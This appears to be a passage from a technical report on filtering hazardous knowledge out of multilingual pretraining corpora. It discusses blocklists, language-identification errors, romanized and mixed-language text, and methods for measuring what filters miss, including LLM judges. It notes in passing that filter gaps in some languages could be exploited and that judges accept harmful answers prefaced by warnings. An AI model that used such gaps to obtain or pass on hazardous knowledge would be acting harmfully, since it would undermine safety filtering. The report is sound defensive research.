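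The monitor recorded 112 outbreak reports the following March, up from a median of 27 for that month in earlier years. The new terms may explain little of this increase, because reports were already rising steeply. Almost three quarters of the reports from 2018 to 2023 came from the last two years of that period.

Official medical vocabularies are another source of keywords. The World Health Organization's disease classification, ICD-10, exists in 42 languages. Lejeune's team compared the English version with their list of 147 names from Wikipedia. They split the ICD-10 entries into 2,991 single words, and every test article contained at least one of them. After they removed grammatical and vague words, 1,347 remained, with 77% recall and 23% precision. The Wikipedia names had 91% recall and 67% precision. News stories rarely use specialised medical terms, so ICD-10 might do better on research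 papers. Keeping its entries as whole phrases would also avoid many false alarms.

### Testing for false alarms

A word on a blocklist can also have a common, harmless meaning in its own language. The Dutch word for bee, *bij*, also means "at" or "with", so a blocklist for beekeeping that included it would flag almost every Dutch page. A developer who doesn't read Dutch might not notice until the filter had removed nearly all the Dutch text from the corpus.

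Public-health text makes a good test for a biological blocklist because it shares much of the vocabulary but is nearly all harmless. The developer can run the list over health news in each language and count the flagged pages. Lejeune's results suggest that many pages could be flagged. A rule that flagged any article mentioning a listed disease even once selected about a fifth of the English and Polish health articles (calculated from the reported precision and recall). Lejeune's team was looking for outbreak reports, but even those would be false alarms for a hazard filter.

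In a two-stage filter, such errors mostly add computing time, because the classifier can still clear the pages. In a filter that uses only a blocklist, like the strong filter in *Deep Ignorance*, they remove health information from the training data.

Counting each term's false alarms shows which terms to drop from a blocklist. *MuTox* (2024), a study of offensive language in speech, checked 110 listed English words this way. Only 59 had a precision above 40%, and common mild insults such as "stupid" caused many of the false alarms. O'Brien's group screened its terms by comparing how often they occurred in hazardous and ordinary biology papers. To do this for a Polish blocklist, a developer would need both kinds of paper in Polish, or translations of the English ones.

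### What offensive-word lists taught corpus builders

Corpus builders have long used lists of offensive words to filter text, and they have often removed too much. The builders of C4, an English web corpus, removed every page containing any word from a list originally made for a search engine's autocomplete. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that this disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the builders of ROOTS, a later multilingual corpus, instead removed pages with a high proportion of flagged words. This keeps pages that mention one such word in passing, but in a hazard filter it could also keep a long document with one hazardous passage.

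The multilingual lists varied greatly in quality. Costa-jussà and colleagues had native speakers check every sentence that their lists flagged in machine translations from English. None of the 1,827 flagged Spanish sentences was a false alarm, compared with 36% of the Persian sentences and 59% of the simplified Chinese ones, of which there were only 49. The team had to leave out two more languages because the lists for those languages contained too many words that are offensive only in some contexts. Most of the lists were translated from an English one, which the researchers say introduced errors and entries that make sense only in English.

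The checkers also looked for inflected forms that the lists had missed, and found them in at most 2.9% of the unflagged sentences sampled in any language. Listing several forms of each word therefore seems to work fairly well. But the checkers ignored offensive words that were missing from the lists altogether, so this figure doesn't measure recall.

Few corpus builders report false-alarm rates for each language. *Towards Leaving No Indic Language Behind* (2022) describes an offensive-word list that cut a corpus of mostly Indian languages by almost 10%, from 23.1 to 20.9 billion tokens, but without those rates it is hard to tell how much of the removed text was offensive.

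### Would a list of names help a classifier outside English?

In Anthropic's experiment, Chen and colleagues instead ran their list of hazardous names alongside the classifier, so that either could flag a document. Used this way, a list can't keep documents from reaching the classifier, but the classifier has to process the whole corpus. Adding the list did not consistently improve the trade-off between removing hazardous knowledge and keeping useful knowledge. The researchers suggest that the classifier may already have caught much of the text containing those names.

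This explanation depends on a strong classifier. Suppose an English classifier catches 90% of beekeeping pages and a keyword list catches 50%. If the classifier catches every page the list does, adding the list gains nothing. Now suppose the classifier catches only 31% of German pages, as in the earlier example of shifted scores, while a German list still catches 50%. Even if the list catches every page the classifier does, the two together catch at least 50%, a gain of at least 19 points over the classifier alone.

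Anthropic's result may therefore not hold in languages where the classifier is weak, though no published experiment seems to have tested this. The gain would also require a list that works in German. A list of English names would match only pages containing names that German writers leave unchanged, and many of those might be the easiest pages for an English-trained classifier to recognise.

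## Romanized, mixed-language and mislabelled text

A German blocklist, or a classifier threshold set for German, helps only if the developer applies it to German pages. Language identification software labels each page's language, usually before any hazard filter runs. If it labels a German page as Dutch, the page goes to the Dutch filter, or may go to none if the developer doesn't have one. In the earlier example of shifted scores, the developer lowered the threshold to 0.076 for German and kept it at 0.5 for English. With those settings, the filter removes a German page about bees that scores 0.2 if the page is labelled German, but keeps it if the page is labelled English.

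### How the software picks a language

Most large corpora rely on language identifiers built with fastText, a low-compute classifier design that Anthropic also tried for detecting hazards. *OpenLID-v3* (Fedorova, Arefyev and colleagues, 2026) explains that fastText adds up embeddings of a text's words and of short runs of letters within them. A linear layer then turns the sum into a probability for each language. The software picks the most probable language, or returns "undetermined" if that probability is below a chosen threshold. *GlotLID* (Kargaran, Imani and colleagues, 2023) introduced an identifier of this kind for 1,665 languages. The identifier now has over 2,000 labels, and the builders of FineWeb2 used it.

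Published accuracy figures for language identifiers depend heavily on the test text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had more than 80 volunteers label lines from web pages in 109 languages, then tested eight identifiers on them. The table shows F1 scores for four of the eight, each averaged with equal weight across only the languages that the identifier supports.

| Identifier | Professional translations | Social media | Web pages |
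|---|---|---|---|
| GlotLID | 96.5% | 85.8% | 68.6% |
| fastText (NLLB version) | 92.2% | 84.9% | 72.6% |
| OpenLID-v2 | 90.4% | 88.7% | 68.0% |
| CLD2 | 87.8% | 85.9% | 79.3% |

CLD2 leads on web pages partly because it supports fewer of the languages (68, against GlotLID's 96). Results are much better when the smallest languages are left out. *MixLID* (Hong, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an earlier version of GlotLID correctly labelled 94.6% of the lines in 58 of the same collection's languages, and that the paper's own identifier reached 96.8%. Large chatbot models don't solve the problem either. In tests by Ortiz Suarez's group, GPT-5 came close to GlotLID in 76 widely supported languages (91.8% against 93.5%) but fell far behind in African ones (66.6% against 90.6%).

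Short passages contain little evidence for a language identifier to use, and benchmarks tend to omit them. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues dropped lines of fewer than 10 characters because many were too short to label meaningfully. Kargaran and colleagues discarded the shortest 35% of sentences in one of their test sets.

Even a modest error rate can fill a small language's collection with text from a larger neighbouring language. In one of Kargaran's tests, the identifier labelled 103 Tibetan sentences as Dzongkha, the national language of Bhutan. The test used equal amounts of text in each language, and 91% of the sentences labelled Dzongkha were Dzongkha. If there were 100 times as much Tibetan, the same error rate would produce 10,300 wrong labels, and that share would fall to 9%. Hazard filtering of the Tibetan text would also suffer, because about a tenth of it would go to the Dzongkha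 filter.

### An early audit and what changed afterwards

Corpus builders have known about mislabelled text for years. For *Quality at a Glance* (Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues, 2021), 51 volunteers checked up to 100 lines from each of 205 single-language collections, drawn from five public datasets. Fifteen collections had no correct sentences. In mC4, 16% of lines were in the wrong language when all audited languages were weighted equally, but only 2.3% when they were weighted by collection size. The figures for OSCAR, another web corpus, were 6.3% and 0.5%. Most of the text was therefore labelled with the right language, and the errors were concentrated in languages with small collections.

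Later corpora use stricter rules and identifiers that cover more languages. The builders of HPLT 3.0 rejected labels with a probability below 0.5 and removed computer code and broken characters. Even so, half of their Bosnian collection was Serbian, because their identifier recognized Serbian only in Cyrillic and Serbs also write in Latin letters. Ligurian, a small language of northern Italy, became what Fedorova and colleagues call a "trash bin" for text that fitted no category.

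Fedorova's team retrained the identifier with Latin-script Serbian and a separate class for text that isn't language. The new version recognised half of 110 Serbian samples from the web, up from none. HPLT 4.0's builders accepted a label only if this identifier and GlotLID agreed. This gave the fewest false labels on standard tests but lost much of the text in small languages.

Mislabelling a Serbian page as Bosnian probably does little harm to hazard filtering, though sending it to a Finnish filter would be much worse. Serbian and Bosnian speakers mostly understand each other, so a classifier or word list that works for Bosnian should catch most hazardous Serbian pages too.

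### Romanized text

Romanized text is written in Latin letters, although its language normally uses another script. An example is *aap kaise hain*, Hindi for "how are you?". *The Invisible Gap* (2026) describes writing in romanized text as the way hundreds of millions of people use digital services.

Romanized words often have no standard spelling. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a word for "complete" that people spell *sampoorn*, *samporan*, *sampuran* or *sumpoorn*. The word exists in both Hindi and Urdu, which are easy to tell apart in their own scripts but look very similar in Latin letters.

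*Bhasha-Abhijnaanam* (Madhani, Khapra and Kunchukuttan, 2023) presents the first language identifier for romanized Indian languages and cites the lack of training data and the similarity of some languages as the main difficulties. The best systems correctly labelled nearly 99% of test sentences in the original scripts but only about 80% of romanized ones. A fastText model, a type light enough for corpus builders to run on all their text, reached 71.5% on romanized text.

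Large web corpora contain little romanized text, partly because builders discard pages when the language identifier is unsure about them. Benton's team reports that Hindi is the only romanized South Asian language in mC4. Discarding these pages also removes any hazardous text in them, just as restricting a corpus to English removes hazardous text in other languages. Better language identification would keep more of these pages, along with any hazardous text they contain.

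### Mixed languages

Code-switching, or mixing languages within one text, causes a different kind of error, because most identifiers give a text only one label. *DIVERS-Bench* (Ojo, Kamel and Adelani, 2025) tested identifiers on sentences that each mixed two languages, covering ten language pairs. It measured how often the two languages an identifier ranked as most probable were both correct. The best result was 16%, for Basque and Spanish, and most scores were close to zero. The identifiers typically found one of the two languages, often English, in about half the sentences. *Code-Switched Language Identification is Harder Than You Think* (2024) also concludes that even the best models it tested are inadequate for finding such text at scale.

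In a mixed-language document, a hazard filter is more likely to miss text in the less prominent language. If a German article on beekeeping has an English abstract and many English references, the language identifier might label the whole document English. The English filter would then probably miss the article if the abstract was vague.

### Other languages inside English corpora

Even corpora labelled English contain text in other languages, which is how GPT-2 learned basic French. In one of its training documents, an English speaker says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no fool. Rathi and Radford draw the general lesson that a developer who filters out whole documents to eliminate such short passages also loses a lot of harmless text.

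Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022), in *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, measured how much non-English text six English corpora contained. They ran the fastText language identifier on every line, except in the large C4 corpus, where they used only the first 50 million documents. They counted a line as non-English if fastText gave another language a score above 0.6. The non-English share was below 1%, but this still came to between 300,000 and 406 million tokens per corpus.

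They also read 200 of the flagged lines from each corpus. Most were in other languages, but 55 of the 200 from a collection of stories were English, often short pieces of dialogue. The totals are estimates because this check doesn't measure how much non-English text the identifier missed.

The researchers then tested English models in about 50 languages, partly by having them label words as nouns, verbs and so on. RoBERTa, an English encoder, was more accurate in languages with more text in its training data, with rank correlations of 0.51 to 0.67. The correlation was weaker for BERT and T5, probably because they replace many unfamiliar characters with a placeholder. The researchers did not retrain a model on purely English text to confirm that the non-English text caused the higher accuracy.

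A removal experiment gives stronger evidence, although its corpus was multilingual. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) studied the 780 billion tokens used to train PaLM, a large Google model. They labelled the language of every token and counted a piece of text as bilingual if it had a long enough run of English and a long enough run of another language. About 1.4% of the pieces were bilingual, and 0.34% contained at least one sentence with its translation. They found over 30 million translation pairs in 44 languages.

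Smaller versions trained without these pairs translated worse. For languages with plenty of text, a model with 1 billion parameters scored 7.4 points lower on BLEU, a 100-point measure of translation quality, when translating into English with no examples in the prompt. A model with 8 billion parameters scored about 2 to 3 points lower in several tests.

These studies show models learning grammar, vocabulary and translation from stray text, but none shows a model learning a technical subject that way. T5's training data was 0.22% non-English. At the same rate, the 500 billion pretraining tokens of the *Deep Ignorance* models would include about 1.1 billion in other languages. Hazardous passages would probably make up a tiny part of that, so deliberately multilingual corpora are the larger concern.

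### How common are these cases in technical writing?

No study seems to have counted romanized or code-switched text in technical documents. The limited evidence suggests that both are mainly informal. Benton's team associates romanized text with messages and social media posts. Briakou and colleagues read 100 English–French pieces of PaLM's training data and found code-switching in 10, mostly in social media conversations. But such conversations made up half of PaLM's data, so they would have dominated the sample anyway.

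Another 21 pieces contained references, meaning names or bibliography entries in their original language. Language mixing in technical writing probably looks more like this, with foreign titles, English terms or an English abstract in a paper otherwise written in one language.

Romanized and code-switched documents are probably a small part of the hazardous text that filters miss, but this is a guess. It could be wrong because people also share practical knowledge in informal places. A beekeeper, for example, might well explain how to catch a swarm in romanized Hindi on a hobby forum. Ordinary technical pages in small languages could be a bigger problem. Nobody seems to have measured how well language identifiers recognise technical papers in languages for which their training data was mostly religious text.

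These cases would also matter more once developers had fixed the others. The original filter missed 90 of the 100 non-English pages in the beekeeping corpus. If five of the 100 were romanized or mixed, catching all five would still leave at least 85 missed pages. But if better filters caught 95% of the other 95 pages, they would miss only about five of those, and the romanized and mixed pages could be half of everything missed.

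### Repairs

A developer can make the filter less dependent on language labels, for instance by running one multilingual classifier on every document. The classifier still needs different thresholds for different languages. When the language identifier is unsure, the developer can apply the lowest threshold among the plausible languages, though this causes more false alarms. Similarly, a blocklist filter can search every page for the terms of all languages. But the same spelling can mean different things in different languages. *Mel* means honey in Portuguese and flour in Norwegian, so a combined beekeeping list would flag Norwegian baking recipes.

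A developer can convert romanized text to the language's usual script before matching, so that one blocklist entry covers all the Latin spellings of a word. The word lists that Benton and colleagues used for 11 South Asian languages average 2.8 spellings per word. The developer must know the language first, because Hindi and Urdu, for example, use different scripts. Alternatively, the developer can add the likely Latin spellings of each term to the blocklist, but some of these will match English words. For example, one spelling of the Hindi word for "closed" is *band*.

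Classifiers can also learn from software-generated romanized text. Benton's team took text in its original script and used a model to generate the eight most likely Latin spellings of each word. They picked one at random, favouring the more likely ones, so that the same word appeared in several forms. A simple identifier trained only on this text scored an F1 of 85.4%, compared with 74.7% for the best earlier system, a neural model that requires more computation. Adding romanized text from the web raised the score to 88.2%.

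The same method could produce hazardous and harmless romanized training examples for a hazard classifier, but no one appears to have tried it. The classifier would need to be tested on text romanized by people, because the earlier identifier scored 96.0% on machine-romanized sentences but only 80.4% on human-romanized ones.

Hong and colleagues trained a language identifier for mixed text that labels each token separately. After training on 123 million single-language examples, it labelled 53.8% of tokens correctly in mixed text. Further training on about 634,000 mixed examples raised this to 93.2%. The test covered 11 language pairs, none of which included an Indian language. Two other methods need no new training. *MaskLID* (2024) describes hiding the features of the dominant language and running an existing identifier again to detect a second language, but in Hong's comparison this labelled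 only about a third of tokens correctly. *Improving Language Identification for Code-Switched Utterances with Integer Linear Programming* (2026) presents a method that can recognise any combination of languages.

Finally, a developer can score passages instead of whole documents, as O'Brien and colleagues did in English. A German passage in a long English document then gets its own score, so the surrounding English doesn't mask it. Labelling the language of each passage is less reliable than labelling whole documents, because a short passage contains less evidence of its language. Passage scoring therefore works best with a multilingual classifier that doesn't need a language label.

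## Measuring what a filter misses in languages its builders cannot read

A developer who has translated training examples, adjusted thresholds or extended a blocklist still has to find out whether the changes worked. Precision is fairly easy to measure, because someone can read a sample of the documents the filter removed. To measure recall, someone has to find the hazardous documents the filter kept, and there may be only a few dozen among millions. O'Brien and colleagues decided that measuring recall would take too much labelling even for their English corpus. In a language the developer can't read, the labelling also requires translators or bilingual specialists.

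### Why a random check finds almost nothing

Suppose a corpus has 10 million German documents, 100 of them about beekeeping. After running a beekeeping filter, the developer asks a German speaker to read 3,000 randomly chosen documents that the filter kept, and none is about beekeeping. If a share *p* of the kept documents were about beekeeping, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is still 5% when *p* is 1 in 1,000. The check therefore can't rule out a share near 1 in 1,000, or about 10,000 documents, which is 100 times as many beekeeping documents as the corpus contains.

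A filter that removed nothing would almost certainly pass this check too. With all 100 beekeeping pages still in the corpus, a sample of 3,000 documents has a 3% chance of including one. The German speaker would have to read about 300,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding one.

Measuring recall precisely takes even more reading. According to *Needle in a Haystack* (Marchant and Rubinstein, 2020), the number of labels needed grows in proportion to *R*(1 − *R*)/(*w*²*ε*), where *R* is the recall, *w* is the acceptable standard error and *ε* is the share of hazardous documents. For a recall of 0.8 and a standard error of 0.05, 128 labels would be enough if half the documents were hazardous. In the German corpus, where hazardous documents are much rarer, the formula gives 6.4 million. That figure assumes a corpus much larger than the sample, and correcting for the corpus's actual size still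 leaves about 4 million.

Lawyers have a similar problem when they search huge collections of documents for evidence. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) analyses a common solution, which is to read a sample of the documents the search retrieved and a sample of the rest. Each sample gives an estimated number of relevant documents, *R*₁ for the retrieved set and *R*₀ for the rest, and the estimated recall is *R*₁/(*R*₁ + *R*₀).

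Small samples tend to make this estimate too high. In one of Webber's examples, a search retrieves 2,000 documents, including 1,000 of the 4,000 relevant ones, so its true recall is 25%. A tester reads 100 of the retrieved documents and 100 of the 100,000 others. Over repeated samples, the estimates average 31%. About one time in twenty, the sample of unretrieved documents contains no relevant ones, and the estimated recall is 100%. Webber points out that people who evaluate their own searches therefore have an incentive to read less. He recommends giving a range instead of a single figure. If the German filter had removed 90 beekeeping pages, the check of 3,000 documents would be consistent with any recall from about 1% to 100%.

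### Reading the likeliest documents first

A tester can save labour by reading more of the documents that scored just below the filter's threshold, where missed pages are most likely to be. Suppose the German speaker reads 2,000 of the 10,000 documents in that band and finds four about beekeeping. The sample is a fifth of the band, so the band probably contains about 20 missed pages. The German speaker also reads 1,000 of the remaining 9.99 million documents and finds none.

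The estimate of 20 missed pages assumes that low-scoring documents are almost never about beekeeping. Each document in the second sample represents nearly 10,000 others, so finding one beekeeping page there would raise the estimate from 20 to about 10,000. The assumption is reasonable in English. It can also hold in a language where all scores are lower by the same amount, because the missed pages still rank above the rest. If the classifier can't distinguish beekeeping pages from others in that language, the missed pages are scattered among millions of low-scoring documents, and a tester who mainly reads documents scoring near the threshold will overlook them.

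Marchant and Rubinstein developed a more flexible version. Their method samples documents at random, with higher odds for those likely to be informative, and weights each label to correct for the uneven odds. After each batch, it uses the new labels to update the odds. It roughly matched or beat the alternatives in six of seven tests. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) presents a related method for rare categories and very few labels. Such methods save the most labels when the model guiding them already ranks documents well, and an English-trained classifier may not do so in German. A developer could instead set the odds with a German word list or a multilingual embedding search, so that the test doesn't depend entirely on the scores it is meant to check.

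### Planting documents with known labels

A developer can send known documents through the filter instead of searching for missed ones. For example, the developer could translate 200 labelled English pages about beekeeping into German, add them to the corpus and count how many the filter removes. If it removes 160, its recall on these pages is 80%, give or take about six percentage points. The developer has to tag the pages and take them out afterwards, or the 40 that passed would end up in the training data.

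Testing a filter on translated pages takes far less work than reading millions of documents, but it assumes that the filter treats those pages like pages originally written in German. The Frontier Model Forum warns that translated tests introduce "translationese", the unnatural style of translated text, and shifts in meaning. Translated tests can also leave out harms that have no English counterpart. For example, a set of beekeeping pages translated from English contains no method that appears only in German sources.

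The report on a multilingual safety test led by Singapore, *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026), contains several examples of these problems:

- A prompt about forging handwriting used a Malay word that means "copy", which made the request sound more innocent.
- Machine translation into Cantonese often produced Mandarin, so a native speaker had to correct a great deal of it.
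- The Persian prompts were in formal language, although people often write to chatbots informally.
- Many technical terms had no clear equivalent in Telugu, and the translations could also repeat mistakes from an earlier translation into English.

Tests on translated pages probably overstate how well a filter works, especially if its classifier was trained on translations by the same system. Translated pages may also keep English terms that a blocklist can match. But a very bad translation could make the filter miss a page it would have caught in good German.

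A small collection of native pages helps show how much recall differs between translations and native writing. If German specialists find 50 pages independently of the filter, a measured recall of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. That is imprecise, but it would be enough to reveal a fall from 80% on translations to 40% on native writing. How the specialists find the pages also matters, because the pages that are easiest to find may also be the easiest for the filter to catch.

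### A good test score and a poor filter

Artificial test documents can mislead developers even when they can read the language. In Anthropic's experiment, the prompted large model had the best score on synthetic documents, an F1 of 0.96. But when Chen and colleagues used it as a second step after the small classifier, the filtering did not reduce hazardous knowledge in a model trained on the remaining data. That model scored slightly higher on WMDP questions than one trained without filtering, although such a small difference could be noise. The small classifier worked better alone, despite its slightly lower score on the synthetic documents.

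Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differed too much from the synthetic ones. They also suspect that harm is difficult to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn finer distinctions from labelled examples. The team had read samples of flagged documents and found that they matched the information it wanted to remove. That is good evidence of precision, but reading flagged documents can't reveal the hazardous ones that a filter left in the data.

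Such synthetic documents already differ from real pages, and translating them into German would add a second difference. A developer can avoid this problem by training a small model on the filtered corpus and testing its knowledge, but this costs much more and requires good questions in both German and English.

### Translating samples for English-speaking experts

The developer can also translate kept documents into English, so that specialists who don't read German can label them. Because hazardous documents are still rare among these, translation is useful mainly for documents that another method has already picked out as likely misses.

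Translation can also change the label. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-4o labelled chatbot answers as harmful or harmless, both in the original language and after translation into English. The two labels matched in 72.4% to 90.1% of cases, depending on the language. Labels for translations by two different systems matched about as often. For Igbo and Swahili, GPT-4o labelled more answers harmful after translation.

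GPT-4o may process English more accurately and so have flagged harm it missed in the original text, or the translations may have made harmless answers look harmful. If the first explanation is right, developers should translate documents before labelling them, but if the second is right, translation would inflate the count of missed text. The results don't show which explanation is right, and human specialists might react differently from GPT-4o.

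Translation errors can also mislead the specialist who judges whether a technical document contains usable detail. If the translator garbles a step in a procedure for moving a hive, a usable page may look like nonsense. A developer could show the specialist two translations and send the page to a bilingual reader when the translations conflict.

### Comparing two independent filters

Biologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching some animals, marking and releasing them, and then catching a second group. The marked share of the second group estimates the share of the population they caught the first time. The same reasoning can be applied to two lists of people, as in *On the Estimation of Homogeneous Population Size in a Complex Dual-record System* (2014), or to two filters.

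Suppose one filter finds 60 German beekeeping pages and another finds 50, after a reader has discarded the false alarms. The first filter found 40 of the second filter's 50 pages, so its recall is about 0.8. The estimated total is 60 × 50 / 40 = 75 pages. Together the filters found 70 different pages, so both missed about five. This estimate doesn't require anyone to read the millions of documents that both filters kept.

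The calculation assumes that the filters are independent, meaning that the second filter is equally likely to find a page whether or not the first one found it. In practice, both filters are likely to find the same easy pages and miss the same hard ones. If the corpus had another 75 beekeeping pages in regional dialects that neither filter recognises, the filters would still find 60 and 50 pages with 40 in common, and the developer would still estimate a total of 75. But the true total would be 150, so the first filter's recall would be 0.4 instead of the estimated 0.8.

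*On the estimation of population size* (2017) says that lists in public health and population research often overlap too much in this way, which makes the estimated totals too low. Even modest dependence can cause a sizeable error. *Estimation of population size based on capture recapture designs* (2021) reports a simulation with three lists, in which people on the first list had a 60% chance of being on the second and everyone else had a 50% chance. The lists together covered 87.5% of the population, but the method estimated that they covered 95.4%.

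The usual error margins don't include this problem. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) describes running a keyword search and a search by meaning on 2,000 prediction markets. The searches flagged 49 and 56 markets, with 30 in common. To estimate the total, the paper uses a version of the formula with a correction for small samples:

estimated total = (49 + 1)(56 + 1)/(30 + 1) − 1 ≈ 91

The 95% range is 78 to 104. The paper uses the result only as a diagnostic, because dependence between the searches would make the result too low. For the German pages, the same method gives a total of about 75, with a range of 69 to 81. The true total in the dialect example is 150.

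*Dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys* (2020) explains that more sophisticated statistics can't remove a bias of unknown size, and proposes wider ranges based on explicit assumptions about how strongly the lists depend on each other. A developer can also reduce the dependence by choosing filters that work differently. Two classifiers trained on translations of the same English pages will probably miss many of the same pages, while a classifier and a word list written by German beekeepers should have fewer misses in common. The classifier and the word list will still both miss a page that language identification has sent to the wrong filters.

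Recall can also look too low if one filter finds mostly research papers and the other mostly forum posts, because they will have few pages in common. But if the two filters were built from the same English material, the developer should treat 0.8 as optimistic.

### Language models as judges

Bilingual experts are scarce, so a developer may want a large language model to label the documents, a role researchers call a judge. Most tests of multilingual judges use chatbot answers, so they give only indirect evidence of how well judges label documents in a training corpus.

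The Frontier Model Forum reports that automated and human verdicts differed in tests led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, with the largest gaps in Japanese and Telugu. The institute ran the tests with government bodies from several other countries and the European Union. They gave two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B, about 700 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and attempts to override a model's instructions. The tests covered ten languages, some with only part of the prompts. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and human annotators then checked its verdicts.

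The judge and the humans disagreed in 18.9% of the Japanese cases, 15.0% of the Telugu, 10.6% of the Mandarin, 8.9% of the Persian, 8.3% of the French and 6.7% of the Korean. The rate was no higher than 5% for each of the other four languages, which include Swahili. The amount of available text doesn't explain this order, because Japanese has far more text than Swahili.

These rates appear to include disagreements about refusals, which don't matter for hazard filtering. In 97% of cases, the French annotators agreed with the judge on whether an answer was acceptable, but they disagreed more often about refusals. The Japanese team published separate counts for 400 answers from each model, which show how well the judge recognised unacceptable content.

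| Japanese answers | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable according to humans | 81 | 30 |
| Of these, unacceptable according to the judge | 41 (51%) | 11 (37%) |
| Acceptable answers that the judge rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |

The judge agreed with humans at least 90% of the time but missed more than half of the unacceptable answers. A judge like this would make a hazard filter look better than it is. Suppose the filter catches 60 of 100 German beekeeping pages and the judge finds only 20 of the 40 it missed. The developer would calculate a recall of 60 out of 80, or 75%, when the true figure is 60%. The error would be larger if the judge and the filter were based on similar models and tended to miss the same pages.

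In Vij and colleagues' tests, disagreements most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge often accepted these answers because of the warning. Technical documents can also put a safety notice before detailed instructions.

The human labels were also imperfect. Most languages had few annotators, and the four Korean reviewers often disagreed and sometimes changed their own verdicts. The Japanese annotators could see the judge's verdict, which may have made them more likely to agree with it. The Japanese team did its work in the months before February 2025, so newer models may be better judges.

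Some later results are more encouraging. *Lingua-SafetyBench* (2026) reports that GPT-5 agreed with human annotators 93% of the time on average across ten languages. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) reports about 94% for a majority vote of several models, on samples of 100 harmful and 100 harmless answers per language. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.65 to 0.69 for Hindi, Bengali and Marathi, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

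But high agreement on a balanced sample is a poor guide to how well a judge will pick out rare documents. Suppose a judge is right about 94% of beekeeping pages and 94% of other pages. In the corpus of 10 million German documents, it would find 94 of the 100 beekeeping pages and wrongly flag about 600,000 others. A judge that called every document harmless would be right 99.999% of the time but would miss all 100 beekeeping pages.

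Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found the same weakness in agreement rates when they gave six judges the same chatbot answers in six languages. On the safety of advice in areas such as finance, one judge's verdicts matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but its Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.09. For violence and other obvious harms, four of the six judges had an alpha of at least 0.75. The researchers caution that alpha can be misleadingly low when nearly all the labels are the same, so it helps to report both measures. For a hazard filter, the developer also needs to know the judge's recall.

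Researchers often don't check LLM judges in the languages where the judges are least reliable. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (2026) reviews 33 papers. In 23 of them, researchers compared the judge with human or other reference labels in at least one language, but sometimes only in English. Eight papers reported no check of the judge, and three of those used it in low-resource languages. One study in the review found weak consistency across 25 languages, with a chance-corrected score of about 0.3, and larger models did not directly improve consistency.

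A judge can still save work by sorting likely misses for human readers. In each language, the developer should also have people read some of the documents that the judge labels harmless, to estimate how many harmful ones it misses. Adding a second judge helps only partly. In *Disentangling Language Effects*, GPT-4o and a newer Gemini model agreed on 72.7% to 86.4% of answers in lower-resource languages, and Gemini labelled fewer of them harmful. Without human labels, a developer can't tell which model is right when they disagree.

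### Scarce experts and secure handling

All these methods depend on some reliable human labels. For weapons-relevant text, the Frontier Model Forum says that graders need native fluency and expertise in the field, and few people have both. A developer can pair an English-speaking specialist with a native speaker who explains passages that the translation leaves unclear. This slows labelling, and the specialist may not know which passages to ask about.

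Security rules further limit the choice of people. The Frontier Model Forum notes that export controls may restrict who can see technical material and in which country. Each additional language can also involve more translators, translation services and labelling platforms, any of which could leak the material. For the Singapore-led tests, the Canadian team kept its data secure by using Microsoft's translator inside Excel, but that data consisted of ordinary chatbot test prompts. A developer with weapons-relevant documents could instead run a translation model on its own computers.

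Documents found to have slipped past the filter need particular care because together they form a ready-made collection of hazardous text. Reviewers may need to see only short passages, and the developer can keep the counts without keeping extra copies. The Frontier Model Forum recommends reporting results separately for each language, since an overall score can hide poor performance in one of them. But people could also use published results for a hazard filter to find the languages it handles worst.

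A developer can do much of the testing on harmless subjects. For example, a German beekeeper with no security clearance could label pages for a beekeeping filter built the same way as the hazard filter. This test would reveal problems with translation, word endings or language labels before any cleared specialist had to read a hazardous page. Recall on real hazards might still differ, because their vocabulary is different and the boundary between harmless and hazardous text is harder to draw.

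## Whether facts learned in one language can be recalled in English

Sampling and planted documents can show how many German beekeeping pages a filter misses, but not what a model can do with those pages. A model that learns from them can probably answer German questions about them. To answer in English, it also needs cross-lingual knowledge transfer, which researchers have measured with harmless facts about people, places and invented products. Their estimates range from almost nothing to about two thirds, partly because the studies tested different models and languages and defined transfer differently.

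### How facts cross between languages, and how they get stuck

If a model represents a German sentence and its English translation with similar enough lists of numbers, a fact learned in German may be available in English too. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) describes such similarities even between models that each learned only one language. The researchers found a rotation that aligns the numbers inside an English model with those inside a French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese one. They inserted the English model's rotated representation of one country into another model that was about to name a different country's capital. In one test, this shifted the prediction to the inserted country's capital in 85% of cases, compared with about 50% for random numbers and 98% for a representation from the same model.

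However, the researchers had to calculate that rotation themselves, and a model in training may never find it. Gaber and colleagues trained a model on two copies of English that differed only in their tokens, so *bee* in one copy was a different token from *bee* in the other. The model learned a similar structure for each copy, and a simple transformation could have aligned much of the two structures. But the model did not link the matching words, and learning facts in one copy did not measurably help it answer questions in the other.

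Names that look alike, such as Turkish *Bulgaristan*, Catalan *Bulgària* and English *Bulgaria*, can link texts about the same subject in different languages. Parallel text, which pairs passages with their translations, shows more directly which words correspond. It helped PaLM translate, but it doesn't necessarily help a model recall facts across languages. Gaber's team added a training step to make a model's representations of matching English and Arabic passages more similar. In other runs, they replaced some words with their translations. Neither method noticeably improved factual transfer.

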